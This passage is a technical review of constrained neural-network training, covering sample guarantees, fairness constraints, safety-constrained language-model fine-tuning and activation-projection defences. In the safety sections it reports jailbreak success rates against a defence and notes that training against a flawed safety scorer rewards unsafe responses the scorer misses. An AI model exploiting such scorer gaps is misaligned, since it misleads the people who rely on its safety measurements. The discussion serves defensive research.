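Learning theory usually justifies training on a sample by uniform convergence, which means that, with enough data, the average loss on the sample is close to the average over the whole distribution for every network in the class at once. It has to hold for every network because training picks one after seeing the sample, and might otherwise pick one that does well only on that sample. For an ordinary average loss, uniform convergence ensures that the best network on the sample is nearly the best on the whole distribution.

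Boero and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for pointwise constraints, using a one-parameter example. The task is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the solution is θ = 0, with an objective of 1. On a sample, θ only has to be at most the smallest observation x₁, so the solution is θ = x₁, with an objective of (1 − x₁)². Uniform convergence holds because the objective does not depend on x and the average constraint value converges at the usual rate. But the error in the optimal value depends on how close the smallest observation is to 0.

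If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the smallest of 1,000 observations lies below 0.003 with 95% probability. If small values are much rarer, so that the probability of a value below x is e^(1 − 1/x), that threshold rises to 0.15, and a million observations reduce it only to 0.07. The smallest observation can be made to converge to zero as slowly as one likes by making small values rarer still.

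The objective converges more slowly than the violation rate. The learned θ violates the constraint only when a new x falls below x₁, and with 1,000 observations the probability of that is at most about 0.3% under either distribution (again with 95% confidence). At θ = 0.15, however, the objective is 0.72, which seems better than the true optimum of 1 because the sample contained none of the rare inputs for which this θ violates the constraint.

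In this example the optimal value is sensitive only to the limit at x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier there is infinite. Boero and colleagues prove that a finite bound γ on the optimal multiplier prevents this problem. With γ = 10, relaxing the limit by 1 on inputs that make up 0.1% of the data can lower the optimal dual value by at most 0.01, so missing those inputs in the sample has little effect. In general, the dual values on the sample and on the population differ by at most 2ζ₀ + γζ with high probability, where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors of the objective and the constraint.

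### Clipping the multipliers

Many problems have no such bound, but a programmer can impose one by clipping, which resets any multiplier above γ to γ. Boero and colleagues prove that clipping is equivalent to relaxing the constraints with a penalty. Each data point gets a slack u(z) ≥ 0, the amount by which it may exceed the limit, and the objective increases by γ times the average slack. In the Lagrangian, the slack appears only in the term (γ − λ(z))·u(z). If λ(z) is below γ, the best slack is zero and the constraint is unchanged. If λ(z) were above γ, unlimited slack would drive the Lagrangian to minus infinity, so maximising the dual excludes such multipliers. Only data points whose multipliers equal γ can have any slack.

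A linear penalty on slack tends to concentrate the slack on a few points. Boero and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave, with a limit on the error at every sample. Clipping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed a small fraction of the limits and produced a smoother curve that generalised better.

Clipping makes a problem easier to learn from samples, but it relaxes the constraints, and a low cap can relax many of them. For the one-parameter example with uniform x and cap γ, the clipped problem is to minimise (θ − 1)² + γθ²/2, and its solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). A cap of 18 gives θ = 0.1, which violates the original constraint for 10% of inputs. A cap of 1 gives θ = 2/3, which violates it for two thirds of inputs.

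### What the theorem guarantees for networks

Boero and colleagues consider the neural network with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the constraint on every training example. They prove that, with high probability, this network satisfies the constraint on all but a fraction ζ_I of the data distribution, where ζ_I is the uniform-convergence error for the yes-or-no question of whether a network meets the constraint. They also prove that the network's loss differs from the best possible loss by at most the sampling errors plus a term that grows with the parametrisation gap.

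The feasibility half of the theorem requires uniform convergence, which restricts how flexible the class of networks can be, but it doesn't require convexity or bounded multipliers. If a class can fit any training set, it contains networks that satisfy every constraint on the sample but violate them elsewhere. The half about the loss, however, requires a flexible class, because otherwise the parametrisation gap is large. For a very large network, the gap may be negligible while ζ_I is too large to be useful.

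The theorem also assumes an exact solution of the constrained training problem, which gradient training does not provide. For training with multipliers, Boero and colleagues claim that at least one of the networks that minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers satisfies every training constraint. Their proof has a gap because it treats the slopes of the dual function as averages of the violations alone, counting satisfied constraints as zero. The slopes are actually averages of the constraint values, so positive and negative values can cancel. For example, suppose two networks both minimise the Lagrangian, one with constraint values of +1 and −1 on two examples and the other with −1 and +1. The average across the networks is zero on both examples, as an optimum requires, but each network violates one constraint.

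Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers most of the data distribution, not every possible input. The part it leaves out may include all of a rare group. The guarantee also stops holding if the distribution changes after training, or if someone deliberately searches for inputs that make the network fail.

### A test on coding tasks

Boero and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether a team of language-model agents will solve a programming problem. Each input consists of the problem and a graph that describes the agents' prompts and how the agents pass information to one another. The problems come from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. The constraint caps the cross-entropy on every example. They compared ordinary training on the average loss, training with one multiplier per example, and training with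 those multipliers clipped at 1, over ten random seeds.

As the theory predicts, the rarer HumanEval examples received larger multipliers. The unclipped method reduced the largest test losses most, and nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 is a weak standard because it corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct answer, whereas a yes-or-no prediction is right only if the loss is below about 0.69.

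The clipped method lowered the HumanEval loss by 11.2% relative to ordinary training and raised accuracy there by 10.0%. On MBPP the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. Boero and colleagues conclude that the method moves capacity away from examples that the classifier already gets right, where a lower loss has little practical value. This is reasonable if only the yes-or-no answer matters. But the 41% higher loss on the more common kind of problem matters to someone who uses the predicted probabilities, for example to decide which tasks to send to a human.

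### An argument that exact constraints are unlearnable

*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, makes a more pessimistic claim about exact equalities, such as the requirement that a network's outputs sum to 1 at every input. Many networks meet this requirement with a final softmax layer, which rescales the outputs to sum to 1. The preprint argues that without such a layer, gradient descent almost surely produces a network that violates the equality at almost every input.

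The argument applies to networks with real-analytic activations, meaning functions that equal a convergent power series near each point. GELU and the sigmoid qualify, and ReLU, which has a kink, does not. An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. The proof uses this fact twice:

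1. With the weights fixed, the amount by which the network misses the equality is an analytic function of the input. The network therefore satisfies the equality at every input or fails at almost every input.
2. Let M be the set of weights that fit the training data exactly. If the network has enough weights, some point of M also produces a violation at a chosen new input. The violation at that input is an analytic function on M and is not zero everywhere. If M is connected, the weights that satisfy the equality form a subset of M with measure zero.
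3. For almost every step size, a gradient step cannot carry a set of starting weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, random initial weights therefore have probability zero of having landed exactly in the good subset. The preprint concludes that the limit of training avoids it too.

The conclusion in step 3 does not follow. M has measure zero in the space of all weights, because requiring an exact fit to the data lowers its dimension. By the same reasoning, the weights have probability zero of being in M after any finite number of training steps, yet the preprint assumes that they converge to M. Gradient descent on x²/2 with a step size of 0.1 likewise converges to 0 from any nonzero start but never reaches it.

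To extend the claim to the limit, the preprint cites proofs that gradient descent avoids saddle points. Those proofs rely on a direction of negative curvature that pushes nearby runs away from the saddle. The points of M are minima, which have no such direction, so nothing pushes runs away from the good points in M.

It may be possible to repair the proof. In an example with two weights a and b and the loss b²/2, M is the line b = 0. Suppose the only good point is a = 0. Gradient descent leaves a unchanged, so a run ends at the good point only if it starts with a = 0, which has probability zero. In the preprint's setting, small gradient steps near M should behave similarly, with each limit point attracting only a thin slice of starting weights. But this needs a separate argument, which the preprint does not make. That argument would also depend on the training loss. If weight decay adds a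 small multiple of a² to the loss in this example, every run converges to a = 0, although a is nonzero at every finite step.

The other assumptions also limit the result. According to the preprint, researchers have constructed datasets for which M is not connected. The theorem is stated for a network with a single output, where the claim is close to trivial because a nontrivial equality on one number has only isolated solutions, so a continuous network that satisfies it everywhere must have a constant output. The preprint covers the interesting case, a network with several outputs, in a remark.

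Most importantly for practice, the theorem covers only exact satisfaction, not satisfaction within a tolerance, as the preprint acknowledges. A network whose outputs sum to 1.000000001 instead of 1 counts as a violation. In ordinary computer arithmetic, even softmax outputs sum to 1 only up to rounding error. The argument also does not carry over to inequalities, such as a cap on the loss. If a network satisfies an inequality by a margin on a closed and bounded set of inputs, all networks with sufficiently similar weights satisfy it too, so the set of weights that satisfy it has positive volume.

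### Constraints met in training and missed on new data

In practice, the more common problem is that a network meets a constraint on the training data but misses it on new data. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues reported this in an early and often-cited paper, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), in which they used fixed-weight penalties. One of their networks diagnosed five conditions from chest X-rays. They measured fairness by the difference between men and women in AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it.

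Without a penalty, the average gap between the sexes was 0.002 on the training data, because the network fitted those data so well for both. A penalty on differences in error rates therefore had almost nothing to correct, and the training gap was still 0.002 when it was added. On the test set, the gap was 0.087 with the penalty and 0.047 without it, but the set had only 234 images, so the increase could be chance. On a validation set of nearly 45,000 images, the gap was 0.007 with or without the penalty, so the experiment is better evidence that the penalty had no effect than that it did harm.

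Their face-recognition experiment shows the failure more clearly. A penalty on the difference in loss between men and women made the network fairer on the training data, but also much less accurate on it. On the validation and test data, the accuracy gap between men and women stayed close to that of the unpenalised network. Overfitting may explain this, or the fairness may have been in the final classification layer, which face-recognition systems discard after training.

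When Cherepanova and colleagues instead penalised unfairness on the validation images, the test gap for X-rays was 0.091. They used held-out data to adjust the network's weights, whereas the remedy by Cotter and co-authors in the previous section uses such data to adjust only the multipliers. A network with millions of weights can overfit the held-out data as well. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) starts from this overfitting problem and proposes fine-tuning only the last layer.

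One penalty, on the difference in average loss, reduced the test gap between the sexes from 0.047 to 0.028, but the differences between age groups grew. More groups could be constrained, but many of them may have no data. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, built a benchmark from US census data that can define up to 5.7 billion protected subgroups, many times the US population, so most subgroups would have no members to train or test on. They also point out that no current algorithm is guaranteed to converge when the objective and the inequality constraints are both non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from samples, as they are in this kind of training. So a network may violate the constraints even on its training data.

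Constrained training succeeds in some studies. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports that it consistently met its fairness thresholds on two standard datasets, Law and Adult, while fixed penalties gave unpredictable results. Training and test accuracy were close, which suggests little overfitting, but constraint violation could still differ widely between training and test data.

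Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how often a pointwise constraint held on training and test images. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits and also reconstruct each image with an error of at most 0.01. In one setting of their method, which raises the penalty weight during training, the network met the limit on 84.2% of training images and 74.6% of test images. With a high fixed penalty, the figures were 85.2% and 82.5%, at almost the same test accuracy. The fixed penalty's better result on test images runs against the general argument for using constraints instead of penalties.

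A likely reason is that the rising penalty acts only on images above the limit. Lanzillotta and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method does not push errors needlessly far below 0.01. But an image just under the limit in training has little margin, so a similar new image can easily land above it. The fixed penalty kept reducing every error, to a training average of 0.0064, compared with 0.0077 for the rising penalty. Training with a stricter limit than the one that has to hold could provide a similar margin for new inputs.

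### What a held-out test certifies

The simplest way to bound the violation rate on new inputs is to test the finished network on data not used to train it. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if there are no violations in 3,000 samples, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. In general, the bound with no violations is roughly 3/n. With one violation in 3,000 samples, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

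The calculation does not require convexity or any knowledge of how training went. It is also much tighter than a bound that covers every network in a class, because a held-out test has to hold for only one network. In the standard uniform-convergence bound that Boero and colleagues quote, one term is about 2.5% for 3,000 samples and 95% confidence, whatever the size of the class, and the term for the flexibility of the class is added to that.

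The developer must finalise the network before the test. If they test 20 versions on the same 3,000 samples and keep one that had no violations, a simple correction for the 20 attempts doubles the bound to about 0.2%. The samples must also come from the distribution on which people will use the network, and they must be independent, so ten photographs of the same person do not count as ten samples.

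This test would almost certainly expose the network from the start of this section, which passed the expected constraint with 1% of its inputs at +1.5, since one would expect about 30 violations in 3,000 samples. A violation rate of 0.1% can still be too high, because a service that answers a million requests a day could have a thousand violations daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million samples without a violation. The bound also doesn't limit how large the violations are.

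## Safety constraints in language-model fine-tuning

Developers want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its answers safe, and several research groups treat this as a constrained optimisation problem. Let r(x, y) be the helpfulness score of response y to prompt x, and g(x, y) its safety score. Two other neural networks, trained on human judgements, supply the scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, study the problem

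maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b.

Here π is the model being tuned and π_ref is the reference model where tuning starts. The KL divergence, averaged over prompts, measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the reference, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The expected constraint requires the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least b.

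### A convex problem over response distributions

If one could freely choose the probability of every response to every prompt, the problem would be convex, because the average scores are linear in these probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them. If some choice of probabilities also improved safety by more than the required amount b, Slater's condition would hold and the duality gap would be zero.

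For a fixed multiplier λ, the best distribution has a formula. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each probability to zero gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + λg(x, y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution is the reference model with its responses reweighted by score. The KL term makes this maximiser unique for every λ, so the ties that caused dual ascent to oscillate in the fairness example cannot occur here. At the optimal multiplier, the formula gives the constrained optimum itself.

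Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use an example with one prompt and two responses, whose helpfulness scores are 1 and 0. The model may give the first response at most 30% of the time, which is exactly how often the reference model gives it. The solution is the reference model, with a multiplier λ of 1. When β is 0.05, the odds of the first response are (3/7)·exp((1 − λ)/0.05), so a multiplier of 0.9 raises its probability from 30% to 76%, and a multiplier of 1.1 lowers it to about 5%. A modest error in the multiplier can therefore cause a large violation when β is small.

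A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes the probabilities of all its responses from shared weights instead of storing each one separately, and the problem is not convex in those weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and refuses a harmful request with log-odds ab. Requiring it to refuse at least 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) gives ab ≥ 1, the non-convex constraint from the first section. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy this constraint, but a model with their average, (0, 0), refuses only half the time.

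### Simultaneous updates and rotation

Josef Dai and co-authors introduced the best-known early method, Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), in 2023. It alternates between a small step on the model's weights and a small step on the multiplier. The weight steps use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much each step changes the model's probabilities. Unlike dual ascent, Safe RLHF updates the multiplier without first maximising the Lagrangian over the weights.

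Li and colleagues point out that such methods have no guarantee for the last iterate, even over distributions, where the problem is convex. They illustrate the difficulty with a bilinear problem. In its simplest form, one player chooses x to maximise the product xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps are

x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x.

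The new squared distance from the solution is (x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each update therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. Over 1,000 updates, the point spirals outward and its distance grows about 145-fold. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. If the update to y instead uses the new value of x, the path stays bounded but still doesn't converge.

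This problem is linear in each variable and so meets every convexity requirement, yet the last iterate diverges. With small enough steps, convexity guarantees only that the average of the iterates approaches the solution. This guarantee is of little use for a language model, because a model with averaged weights does not necessarily have the average behaviour of the models it was made from.

However, the example has no counterpart to the KL term, which damps the rotation by pulling the model towards a single answer, so it does not prove that simultaneous training must fail for language models. In the two-response problem, Li and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.6 and found that the standard simultaneous updates never converged. Linearising these updates around the solution shows that they move away from it if the multiplier's step size is above β/(0.3 × 0.7), about 0.24. With a smaller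 step, they would have converged from nearby starting points, but no comparable calculation is available for a transformer's weights.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues propose a different remedy, called optimistic updating, in which each player reacts to a prediction of the other's next move. In a simple version, each step replaces the current gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, which assumes the gradient will keep changing as it just has. In the bilinear example with a step size of 0.1, after the first few steps, each update multiplies the distance by about 0.995, and over 1,000 updates the distance shrinks about 160-fold.

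The algorithm makes the prediction explicit by first computing a provisional model and multiplier from the previous round's information. It then makes the real update from the old position using those provisional values. When the optimisation is over response distributions, the last iterate provably converges to the optimum, with an error bound that falls by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0.

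The result extends to weights through natural-gradient steps, which measure a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than how far it moves the weights. If a model had a separate weight for every prompt-response pair, these steps would reproduce the distribution updates exactly. For models with shared weights, the proof also assumes that the log-probabilities are Lipschitz in the weights, that some permitted weights strictly satisfy the constraints, and that each update has an error of at most ε. Under these assumptions, the last iterate is within a bounded distance of the optimum.

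That distance depends on ε and p_min, and both are problematic. Li and colleagues say that large enough batches can make ε arbitrarily small, but they define ε as the difference from an exact natural-gradient step. In a transformer, even an exact step only approximates the best change in the distribution, and larger batches do not remove that error. p_min can be no larger than one divided by the number of possible responses, so for responses of 512 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 32,000, it is below 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

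Another experiment compared the optimistic method with standard updates on Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The optimistic runs met the safety constraint and scored higher on helpfulness, while the standard runs became less safe. But the experiment used large step sizes chosen specifically to make the standard method unstable, so it shows that the optimistic method tolerates bad settings better, not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline. The implementation also simplified the theorem's algorithm by using ordinary PPO steps for the model and extrapolating only the multiplier. In the bilinear example, extrapolating only one of the two variables removes nearly all the growth but does not make the iterates converge.

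### One-shot and iterative dualisation

The rotation arises because the model and the multiplier are updated at the same time. Xinmeng Huang and co-authors avoided this in 2024 by finding the multiplier before training the model. Substituting the closed-form distribution into the Lagrangian gives the dual function β·E[log Z(x)] (with the safety score measured relative to its required level), which is convex in λ. Sampling responses from the reference model and reweighting them by score gives an estimate of its slope without any training. Once λ is known, a single training run maximises r + λg minus the KL penalty.

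This one-shot method doesn't produce a sequence of models, so it can't oscillate between them. However, it relies on the trained model matching the closed-form distribution and includes no check that it does. The multiplier can also be hard to estimate. With β = 0.1, a response whose combined score is one point higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight, so the estimate for a prompt may depend on only one or two of its sampled responses.

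Zhang and colleagues run dual ascent starting from the one-shot multiplier, and they base each update to the multiplier on the measured safety of the trained model.

Their theory adapts the parametrisation-gap theorem from the fairness section. ν measures how closely the weights can match any response distribution, in both its probabilities for every prompt and its KL divergence from the reference model. As before, if the model exactly maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, the error in the average safety score is at most proportional to √ν. They prove a similar bound for the one-shot method.

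The justification given for a small ν is a theorem that large enough transformers can approximate any function from sequences to sequences. However, the main experiments trained only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to otherwise frozen weights. These adapters can reach far fewer distributions than a transformer of unlimited size, and nobody has measured ν for them.

When Zhang and colleagues allow for sampling noise and imperfect training, their theorem's guarantee applies to the best multiplier found during the run, not to the last iterate. It holds for the exact maximiser of the Lagrangian at that multiplier, which may not be the model that training found.

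The theory also does not explain why repeating the process should help. If the multipliers are equal, the iterative method's bound on the safety error is at least twice the one-shot method's. The iterative method's practical advantage probably comes from measuring the trained model, which lets later rounds correct errors that the bounds treat as unavoidable.

### The 2025 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Alpaca-7B with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of paired responses labelled for helpfulness and safety. They scored responses with the Beaver reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, negating the cost so that higher meant safer. In each of the iterative method's four rounds, they sampled 64 responses to each of 600 prompts, updated the multiplier, and trained for one pass over the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better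 and worse responses. They also trained the one-shot method for four passes. The table gives the average improvements over the reference model on test prompts.

| Required safety improvement | Safety, iterative | Safety, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
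| 7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

The iterative method met six of the seven thresholds and the one-shot method met two. The iterative method was also more helpful at every threshold. It missed only the threshold of 4, and that miss is within the margin of error, since the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 4.2. Its results for thresholds 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, so they may come from the same model or from a copying error. The iterative method took about six hours of computing per model, about two and a half hours more than the one-shot method.

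A second experiment imposed constraints on harmlessness and humour at once, using LLaMA2-7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe the constraints as generally satisfied, but by the strict standard they set for the first experiment, the model met both in only 7 of 14 combinations of required improvements. Four of the seven misses were within the margin of error. The largest miss occurred when the required improvements were 0.3 in harmlessness and 1.2 in humour, and the model achieved 0.18 and 0.94.

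These results support repeated measurement and correction as a practical method. They do not test the theorem, because testing it would require varying ν, and the paper says that larger models remain untested.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adjustable multiplier. They maximise

E[r] − λ·max(0, E[c] − d),

where c is a harmfulness score, d is its limit and λ is now a fixed weight. The penalty is zero whenever the average harmfulness is within the limit.

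In their theorem, the optimal model exceeds the limit by at most ε if helpfulness scores are at most R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε. Let v be the optimal model's violation. Its penalised score is at least that of any feasible model, so λv is at most the difference between the two models' average helpfulness. If scores run from 0 to R_max, this gives v ≤ R_max/λ. If they run from −R_max to R_max, as the theorem allows, it gives only v ≤ 2R_max/λ. For example, suppose R_max = 1 and λ = 10, and the only choices are a feasible model with a helpfulness of −1 and a model with a helpfulness of 1 and a violation of 0.19. The second is optimal, with a penalised score of −0.9 against −1, but its violation exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.1. The theorem holds if the required λ is doubled to 2R_max/ε.

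The argument holds without convexity, but only at the global maximum of the penalised objective, which gradient training of a transformer's weights is not guaranteed to find. The required penalty can also be very large. With helpfulness scores between 0 and 1 and a tolerated violation of 0.01, λ must be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they use a fixed, moderate λ and that their algorithm does not use R_max. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover the models they trained.

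A moderate penalty may still work well. In a convex problem that satisfies Slater's condition, such a penalty gives exactly the constrained solution once λ exceeds the optimal multiplier. For the two-response problem, any λ above 1 is enough, whereas the theorem would require 100 to keep the violation below 0.01. This argument relies on convexity over distributions, so for a transformer it is a reason to try the method but not a guarantee. Very large weights also have a practical drawback, because the penalty's gradient jumps from zero to its full size as soon as the estimated average crosses the limit.

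Human judges preferred the new method to Safe RLHF for harmlessness on 1,172 prompts, with a win rate of 59%. Pandit and colleagues changed the harmfulness model as well as the penalty, so this comparison cannot show how much the penalty contributed. They state that their method enforces safety only on average, not for each response.

### Projecting activations onto a learned polytope

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses projection to intervene on individual responses. The method modifies the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and leaves its weights unchanged. It learns a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, that is meant to contain the activations of safe text. Before the model produces each token, the method checks whether the current activations lie inside this region and, if not, looks for the nearest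 activations that do.

Chen and colleagues adapt a general result about safe behaviour. If safety is a linear limit on the average features of a policy, then any mixture of safe policies is also safe, so examples of safe policies define a convex region that contains no unsafe ones. Computing that region is impractical when a layer has 4,096 activations, so they instead train a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe and use its flat boundaries as the faces of the region. This loses the original guarantee, because the classifier can put unsafe text inside the region. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples was between 84% and 91%, depending on the model.

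The convex projection theorem does not apply either. The polytope is convex in a set of features, but the method computes these from the activations with a layer that replaces negative values with zero, so the corresponding set of activations need not be convex. For example, suppose a single activation h has features max(0, h) and max(0, −h), and their sum must be at least 1. This constraint is linear in the features, but it means |h| ≥ 1, which describes two separate regions equally far from h = 0. The method also measures distance as the sum of absolute differences, for which the nearest point may not be unique even in a convex set. And since it takes only a few Lagrangian steps towards the nearest point, the result may still lie outside the region.

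The non-convex part is useful in practice. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra layer and applied the polytope directly to the activations, the average attack success rate rose from 1.7% to 51.5% on Ministral-8B and from 0.1% to 5.9% on Llama2-7B, but fell slightly on Qwen2-1.5B.

With the full method, the average success rate over nine kinds of attack fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The training data came from the three most effective attacks on each model, so the defence also worked against some attacks absent from that data. However, it made the output incoherent under many attacks, especially for Ministral-8B.

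Even an exact projection would ensure only that the activations of one layer lie in the learned region. The later layers still turn those activations into text, and the construction does not prove that the text will be safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory.

### Projecting gradients onto a null space

Projection can also protect existing safe behaviour while a model learns something else. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero. Null-space methods remove the part of each training update that would affect chosen safety measurements.

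One version takes the proposed weight change d and subtracts its component along the gradient of a safety score s, so the remaining change is perpendicular to ∇s. The subspace of such changes is convex and the projection is exact, but the score stays constant only to first order. Suppose s = ab, the output of the two-weight network for an input of 1. At any point (a, b), the direction (a, −b) is perpendicular to the gradient (b, a). A step of 0.1 times this direction changes the score to (1.1a)(0.9b) = 0.99ab, and twenty such steps lower it by 18%. Two hundred steps a tenth of the size lower it by only 2%, so smaller steps reduce the drift but do not eliminate it.

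Another version of the constraint preserves the network's outputs exactly on a chosen set of safety examples. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs it receives while the network processes those examples. If every update Δ satisfies Δxᵢ = 0 for all i, then (W + Δ)xᵢ = Wxᵢ, and the layer's output on those inputs is unchanged. If all the layers follow this rule and nothing else in the network changes, each layer in turn receives the same inputs as before, so the network's output on the safety examples is unchanged (apart from rounding), whatever the shape of the loss.

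This guarantee is exact for the stored texts but does not extend to paraphrases of them or to new attacks. Storing more examples leaves less room to learn, because every token supplies its own input vector. One hundred examples of 50 tokens give 5,000 vectors, and if these span all 4,096 input dimensions of a layer, the only permitted update is zero. A common compromise is to protect only the directions in which the inputs vary most, which makes the guarantee approximate. The optimiser can also break the guarantee. Adam, for example, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the final update must be projected as well as the gradient. The method also preserves any unsafe answers the model already gave to the stored prompts.

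### The score and actual safety

The multiplier and penalty methods constrain a score produced by another neural network. If the score is wrong, a model can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe, or it can become less helpful to avoid harms that do not exist. Pandit and colleagues found large errors in the Safe RLHF cost model, which comes from the same project as the scores used in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, the cost model rated 94 as safe, while human reviewers judged at least 714 safe. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a response that refused to help obtain government secrets and called the attempt "dangerous and unethical".

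They attribute part of this to the cost model's training, which uses comparisons between pairs of responses as well as safety labels. When both responses are safe, the comparison still pushes up the harm score of the slightly worse one. Five responses have five labels but ten possible pairs, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

Their replacement, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, agreed much better with people. On XSTest, an outside benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.96 on their model's responses, against 0.32 for the old cost model and 0.92 for human reviewers. But reviewers judged 56 of the 898 responses it rated safe (about 6%) to be unsafe, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Training against such a score can increase this share, because the model is rewarded for unsafe responses that the scorer misses.

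Even if the score measured safety perfectly, the constraint would apply only to its average over prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that, with a required improvement of 5, their method produced fewer responses with safety scores below −20 than the one-shot method did, but the constraint does not limit how many such responses remain. The constraint also applies only to the mix of prompts used in training, so it does not cover a user who sends only jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

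## KKT points reached by ordinary gradient descent

In the methods so far, a developer writes down a constraint and changes the training to enforce it. Plain gradient descent on a classification loss has no such constraint, but under certain conditions the weights it produces still approach a KKT point of a constrained problem. Researchers call this an implicit bias and study it mainly to explain why networks trained without explicit limits often do well on new data.

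### The margin problem

A network Φ(θ; x) with weights θ is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by cᴸ. The two-weight network, with output abx, has order 2, because doubling both weights quadruples the output. A deeper network made only of weight matrices and ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero) is homogeneous of order equal to its number of layers. Biases (constants added inside the network) and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) usually break homogeneity. Transformers have skip connections, so the theorem below does not cover them.

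Suppose that each label yᵢ is +1 or −1 and that the sign of the output is the prediction. The margin of example i is yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Scaling up the weights raises the margins of a correct network without changing any prediction. A fair comparison therefore uses the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ. Maximising it is equivalent to this problem:

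minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to minimising the norm of the weights while keeping every margin at least 1. This is because one can rescale any weights that classify every example correctly until their smallest margin is exactly 1, and the shortest rescaled weight vector has the largest normalised margin. If the two-weight network has a single example with input 1 and label 1, the constraint is ab ≥ 1 and the solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

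### Why the weights approach a KKT point

The main theorem comes from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. It has four conditions:

1. The network is homogeneous and satisfies a mild regularity condition, which almost all networks do.
2. The loss falls off exponentially as the margin grows, as cross-entropy does.
3. At some point in training, the loss is low enough to imply that the network classifies every training example correctly.
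4. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. For smooth networks, gradient descent with small enough steps also works, but ReLU networks are not smooth.

The loss then goes to zero, the weights grow without bound, and every limit point of their direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that under gradient flow the direction converges, so there is only one limit point. Neither result establishes whether training will reach the third condition.

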